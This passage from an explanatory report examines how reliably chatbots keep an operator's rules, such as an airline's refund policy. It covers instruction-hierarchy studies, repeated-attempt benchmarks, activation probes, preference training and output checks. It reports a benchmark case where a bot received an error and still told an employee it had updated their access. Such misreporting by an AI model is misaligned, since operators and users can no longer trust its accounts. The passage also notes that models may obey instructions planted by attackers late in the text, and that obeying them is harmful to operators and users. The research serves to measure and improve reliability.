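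| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

The largest model usually did much better than the smallest, but performance didn't improve steadily with size. On the sums, the 27-billion-parameter model failed more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter one. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings of the instruction, so whether it obeyed depended largely on the phrasing. All the models answered at temperature zero and without reasoning first.

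This seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' claim that larger models return to their pre-training behaviour more readily, but Ji and colleagues trained their models further, whereas Farajidizaji and Raina changed only the instruction. A larger model could be better at following a new instruction and also quicker to lose earlier training. Farajidizaji and Raina also didn't test base models, so the habit of giving the usual answer could come from post-training, which contains many questions with correct answers.

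Kumar and colleagues' results fit elasticity better. They compared standard training with their curriculum on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The curriculum led to fewer harmful replies, and the gap grew with model size from 1.6 points to 13 and then 29, mainly because standard training worked less well on the larger models. With the curriculum, the harmful rate stayed between 2% and 8% for all three. The results come from one training run per size, and larger models may also be better at writing answers that count as harmful.

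None of these Qwen models is close in size to the leading commercial ones. Farajidizaji and Raina cite a 2025 finding by Murthy and colleagues that even large chatbots can fail to follow simple instructions to change an answer. In Camassa and Shiller's tests, Qwen3 235B followed far fewer of the fixed-answer instructions than Llama 3.3 70B, despite having more than three times as many parameters. The much newer Claude Opus 4.6 fell between the two.

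## What this means for enforcing an operator's rules

Suppose the airline adds "Never promise a refund" to its system prompt. The model calculates each token from a context that now includes this line, so promises of refunds become less likely. They remain possible because every reply keeps some probability.

As an invented example, suppose that without the operator's line in the prompt, the bot would promise a refund to 20% of customers who complain about a cancelled flight. If the line divides the odds of a promise by 50, the rate falls to 0.5%. If a long, angry message would otherwise produce a promise 80% of the time, the same line reduces the rate only to 7.4%.

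Program code can rule out an outcome. Suppose the airline's bot can pay a refund only by calling a function that rejects every request without an employee's approval. The bot then can't pay an unapproved refund, however often the model generates the request. The function might contain a bug, but a developer can find and fix it by reading the code and testing each branch, whereas nobody can check the effect of a sentence in a prompt that way.

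Code can block only what it can detect, though. Payments are easy to detect, but promises are harder because they can be worded in many ways. For example, "we'll put that back on your card" promises a refund without using the word "refund".

### From one reply to a whole conversation

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but a conversation contains many replies. If each reply has probability q of breaking the rule, independently of the others, then

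P(at least one breach in n replies) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5% and n = 20, this comes to about 9.5%, or 95 conversations in every 1,000.

Breaches in a real conversation are not independent, because all the replies share a system prompt, a customer and a history. A customer who badly wants a refund will probably ask more than once, and persona drift can affect several replies in a row. A promise also stays in the context after the bot makes it, and Camassa and Shiller found that chatbots often continue the pattern of their earlier replies even when this violates an instruction.

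The table compares three ways in which the same average rate of 0.5% could arise in conversations of 20 replies.

| Pattern of breaches | Conversations with a breach | Breaches per affected conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every reply has a 0.5% chance | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Replies have a 10% chance in 5% of conversations and none in the rest | 4.4% | 2.3 |
| Every reply is a breach in 0.5% of conversations | 0.5% | 20 |

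Clustering therefore means that fewer customers receive a promise, but each of those customers receives more promises. If q varies between conversations, the probability of at least one breach is 1 minus the average of (1 − q)ⁿ. That average can only rise when q varies more around the same mean, so 9.5% is the highest this probability can be under this kind of clustering.

But the calculation depends on an accurate average rate, and clustering makes that rate harder to measure. If all the breaches occur in the 5% of conversations with angry customers, an operator that tests only with calm customers will find none, however many tests it runs.

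Clustering also makes the first breach more informative. In the middle row of the table, a promise means that the conversation is one of the risky ones, so the chance of another promise in the next reply is 10%, twenty times the average. If software handed each conversation to an employee after the first promise, it would prevent about 56% of all breaches, compared with about 5% if breaches were independent.

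### Passing every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one attempt. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service bots, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If θ is the chance of success on a task, then

pass^k = average of θᵏ over all tasks

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. An operator whose bot has to follow its rules with every customer needs to measure pass^k.

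According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each τ-bench task gives a simulated customer an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. It gives the bot tools for looking up and changing records, and a set of rules about matters such as refunds and change fees. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the original retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time.

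Newer models have the same problem on harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) added a banking version with 97 tasks, in which the bot must find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. The best system, which used GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt, and no system completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, since the best single-attempt score was still only 39.7% when the researchers put the necessary documents into the context.

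The most recent results come from a similar benchmark outside the τ-bench family. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and consulting. A program checked whether the records ended in the correct state, with no missing or extra changes.

| Model | One attempt | pass^20 | Tasks completed every time | Tasks never completed |
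| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing each task on each attempt, it would succeed on all 20 attempts at a task only 0.03% of the time. Its real score is much higher because its failures cluster in certain tasks, much as breaches can cluster in certain conversations. It completed 241 tasks every time, never completed 106, and had mixed results on only 160. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same score on one attempt but had mixed results on 334 tasks. An operator using Claude Opus 5 could give the 106 tasks to employees and rely on the model for the 241, but would have much more trouble deciding when to trust GPT-5.4.

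Li and colleagues estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task that a model completes 19 times out of 20 still scores 36%, which is why GPT-5.4's overall score is higher than 25%, the share of tasks it completed every time.

These scores don't show how often the models broke a rule. In about 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the model didn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup. The simulated customers were also cooperative and never changed their aims, so a real customer who argues could cause breaches that the benchmark doesn't measure.

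The benchmark does show that an operator can miss failures if it checks only what its bot wrote. In a separate analysis of 12 models, about 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the bot had called a tool that changes records. In one failed attempt, the bot tried to upgrade an employee's access to an internal system, received an error, and then told the employee that it had updated the access.

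### What developers promise operators

Many AI companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's when the two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, quoted in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), said that the developer's (here, the operator's) message should take precedence in such a conflict. Later editions call this ranking a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules at the top, then the operator's and then the user's.

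Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the operator to an employer whom Claude should trust considerably but not unconditionally. Operators may restrict what Claude helps with, and need not give a reason if a legitimate one is plausible. But they may not turn Claude against its users. By default, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

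Both documents allow an operator to forbid the model from promising refunds, but not to have it tell customers falsely that they have no right to one. The documents describe how the two companies want their models to behave, but neither gives a figure for how often a model will follow an operator's rule.

### How often the operator's instruction prevails

In a study reported in February 2025, Geng and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 combinations of tasks and conflicting instructions. The system prompt contained one instruction, such as to write at least ten sentences, and the user's message contained a conflicting one, such as to write fewer than five. The models followed 75% to 91% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt only 9.6% (a small Qwen model) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

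The researchers labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model to follow Constraint 1 if they conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B's obedience rose from 14% to 76% when this guidance was in the system prompt and to 80% when it was in the user's message. Stating the priority explicitly therefore mattered much more than which role stated it, although a real customer won't label a request as the less important one.

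These models are now old, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the system role from the effect of coming first. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried to separate them by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing only its position, its role in the chat template, and any label naming its source. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, on tasks that included choosing which tool to call, where to write a file and how to format an answer.

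When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, and conflicted with a later one, the results depended heavily on the model family.

| Model family | Followed the operator's instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 63–76% |

These figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction. With those replies included, the two gpt-oss models followed the operator 35% and 51% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which may explain its advantage, although the model families also differ in other ways.

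Position itself had a strong effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the rate fell to between 23% and 63%. An operator who tests a conflict by typing both instructions into one message could therefore get a misleading result.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, where the model had no task tools. The chat templates also place tool descriptions in the system message, so the instruction's position relative to those descriptions may explain the drop.

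Moving the rule to the end raised the rate at which Qwen 3 models followed the operator by 20 to 48 points, though most of them still followed the other instruction more often. The gain for gpt-oss was 12 to 20 points. An operator could try repeating its refund rule after the customer's latest message, if the chat template allows this. But Laddha and colleagues warn that a preference for recent text also makes models more likely to follow instructions that an attacker has planted in that text.

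All these conflicts were short and artificial, and the results may not apply to commercial models that operators can only rent. *Position, Role or Label?* still gives an operator good reason to test where a rule works best before relying on the system prompt.

### Reading the outcome in advance

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked inside models for signs of which of two conflicting instructions they would follow. The 41 conflicts they tested concerned features such as language, format and tone. Across eight models, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96%, although every model could nearly always follow either instruction when it was given alone.

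They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama's activations at the last token before the reply. It predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97%, which is the average of its accuracy on replies that obeyed the system prompt and on replies that obeyed the user. Much of this could have come from the conflicts themselves, because the model nearly always resolves some of them the same way. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points.

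By the time Llama begins its reply, its activations largely indicate whether it will obey the operator. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training affects the first few tokens most. It also means the model can ignore the system prompt even though its activations contain usable information about the conflict.

Changing the outcome was harder than predicting it. On four of the conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions, one for each conflict, to Llama's activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 16%, and in two of the eight arrangements tested, the averaged direction barely improved compliance at any strength.

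An operator that runs an open model could use a probe to detect when the bot is likely to break a rule, and hand the conversation to an employee before it replies. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't test this, and if breaches are rare, most alarms could be false. For example, if the bot broke the rule in 0.5% of replies, and the probe correctly identified 97% of breaches and 97% of compliant replies, there would be about six false alarms for every real one.

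### Training on conflicting instructions

Developers usually teach the hierarchy with invented conflicts. Each training example contains a higher-priority instruction, a conflicting lower-priority one, a good reply that obeys the former and a bad reply that obeys the latter. Direct preference optimisation then minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. With β = 0.1, a common setting, multiplying the odds in favour of the good reply by 22,000 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep pushing the bad reply down without ever excluding it.

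In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which state what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. They found that the examples OpenAI and NVIDIA had published included conflicts between constraints, and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

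They created 9,544 examples of the missing kind from pairs of text-processing commands. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The good reply is the user's message in tags, and the bad one is the system message with its case swapped. Short programs produce both replies, so nobody has to judge which is correct. To give the good reply, the model has to treat the user's message as text to process, even though it reads like a command.

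Chen and colleagues measured the effect by dividing a model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. Across four benchmarks, training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. The benchmarks covered rules, access controls, languages and tools, none of which closely resembled the training examples. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points.

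Adding the new examples to 6,306 existing ones improved the ratio by another 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with the existing examples alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of that improvement may have come simply from more training.

In a few categories the models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests they had learned to resist lower-priority text too readily. For the airline, this could mean a bot that ignores a customer's reasonable request. Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained model, and a customer who keeps trying new arguments for a refund might succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests.

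### Following the refund rule through the available measures

An operator can do several things to make its bot keep the refund rule, and each addresses different causes of inconsistency.

Clearer wording helps when the bot's behaviour depends on how a customer phrases the request, or when the rule itself is ambiguous. "Never promise a refund" doesn't specify what the bot should write instead, or whether "you should qualify" counts as a promise. A better rule might be "If a customer asks for money back, explain that the refunds team decides and give the link to the form." Because the opening of a reply strongly affects the rest, an instruction that suggests an opening may work better than a prohibition, though the airline would have to test this.

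*PolicyGuard* (2026) found that models reviewing contracts at temperature zero sometimes gave different decisions on repeated runs, and that these unstable decisions were concentrated on clauses whose relation to the policy was unclear. The airline's system prompt could also contradict itself, for example if an instruction to do whatever it takes to satisfy customers conflicts with its other instructions.

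A model can help to find such contradictions, but the operator has to ask it to. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on user requests that contained contradictory requirements. When asked to look for conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an average of 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When given only the request, it mentioned the conflict just 45% of the time. GPT-4o answered 97.5% of requests with one or two conflicts without mentioning them.

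A correct chat template prevents the model from suddenly breaking out of the assistant role, and it marks the refund rule as the operator's. The airline's developers should inspect the exact text that reaches the model and repeat the check whenever they change the software. Even with a correct template, the model may not follow the rule, as the results for Qwen show.

Running the same input several times can help an operator diagnose a rule breach, though it won't fix the cause. If the chatbot breaks the rule every time, the problem is probably in the rule's wording or the model's training. If it does so only occasionally, a lower temperature may help.

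An operator needs about 600 replies without a breach to be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 0.5%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%. The replies should come from separate conversations, because repeating one polite question tests only how the bot answers that question. The conversations should represent real use, including ones with angry customers, long pasted complaints, or promises the bot has already made.

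*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how often a bot follows the rules, how often it attempts a prohibited action, and how often the software blocks the attempt. It also advises setting a minimum acceptable result for each measure before testing, and not combining the measures into one score. In a combined score, a bot's perfect answers to booking questions could offset its prohibited refund promises.

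**Fine-tuning.** The airline could make the bot less likely to promise refunds by training it on conversations in which refund requests are handled correctly. This could work whether the behaviour comes from the base model or from the vendor's post-training. But fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and results vary with the random seed, so the airline would have to train several versions and test each one. If it later allowed the bot to offer refunds for long delays, it would have to retrain the model, whereas it could change a system prompt in minutes. Fine-tuning makes most sense for rules that rarely change and that the bot still breaks after the operator has improved the prompt.

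**Checks on the output.** A separate program can check each reply for promises of money before it is sent. This works whether a promise came from sampling, the base model or a faulty server. If the bot breaks the rule in 0.5% of replies and the check catches 95% of the breaches, one reply in 4,000 still contains a promise, and about 0.5% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one. The real figures could be higher, because indirect promises may be harder both for the bot to avoid and for the check to catch.

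False alarms add up in the same way. A check that wrongly stops 1% of harmless replies would interrupt about 18% of 20-reply conversations.

The software also needs something to send when it blocks a reply. Generating another reply works well if the breach was an unlucky sample, since the second reply would break the rule only 0.5% of the time. But in a context where the bot promises a refund 60% of the time, three replies in a row would all contain a promise 22% of the time. A fixed message referring the customer to the refunds team avoids this problem.

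**Limits on what the bot can do.** The function that requires an employee's approval protects the airline's money whatever causes the bot's inconsistency, as long as the bot has no other way to make a payment. But it doesn't withdraw a promise the bot has already made.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a chatbot reply that contradicted its policy. Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, on a page the reply linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, but the tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages.

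Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the reply could have been a prewritten answer that contradicted the policy. Nothing in the decision connects the reply to a base model. The airline would have been just as liable if the cause had been a language model happening to sample a wrong answer.

To rule out such a promise, an airline would have to stop the model from writing freely about refunds. Software could detect questions about money and answer them with text approved by the airline's staff, filling in the fare, the deadline and similar details from the airline's records. The bot could then make an unauthorised promise only if the software failed to recognise a refund question, or if the model mentioned refunds while answering something else. To remove that risk too, the airline would have to restrict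 every reply to approved text, and the bot could no longer answer questions that staff hadn't anticipated.
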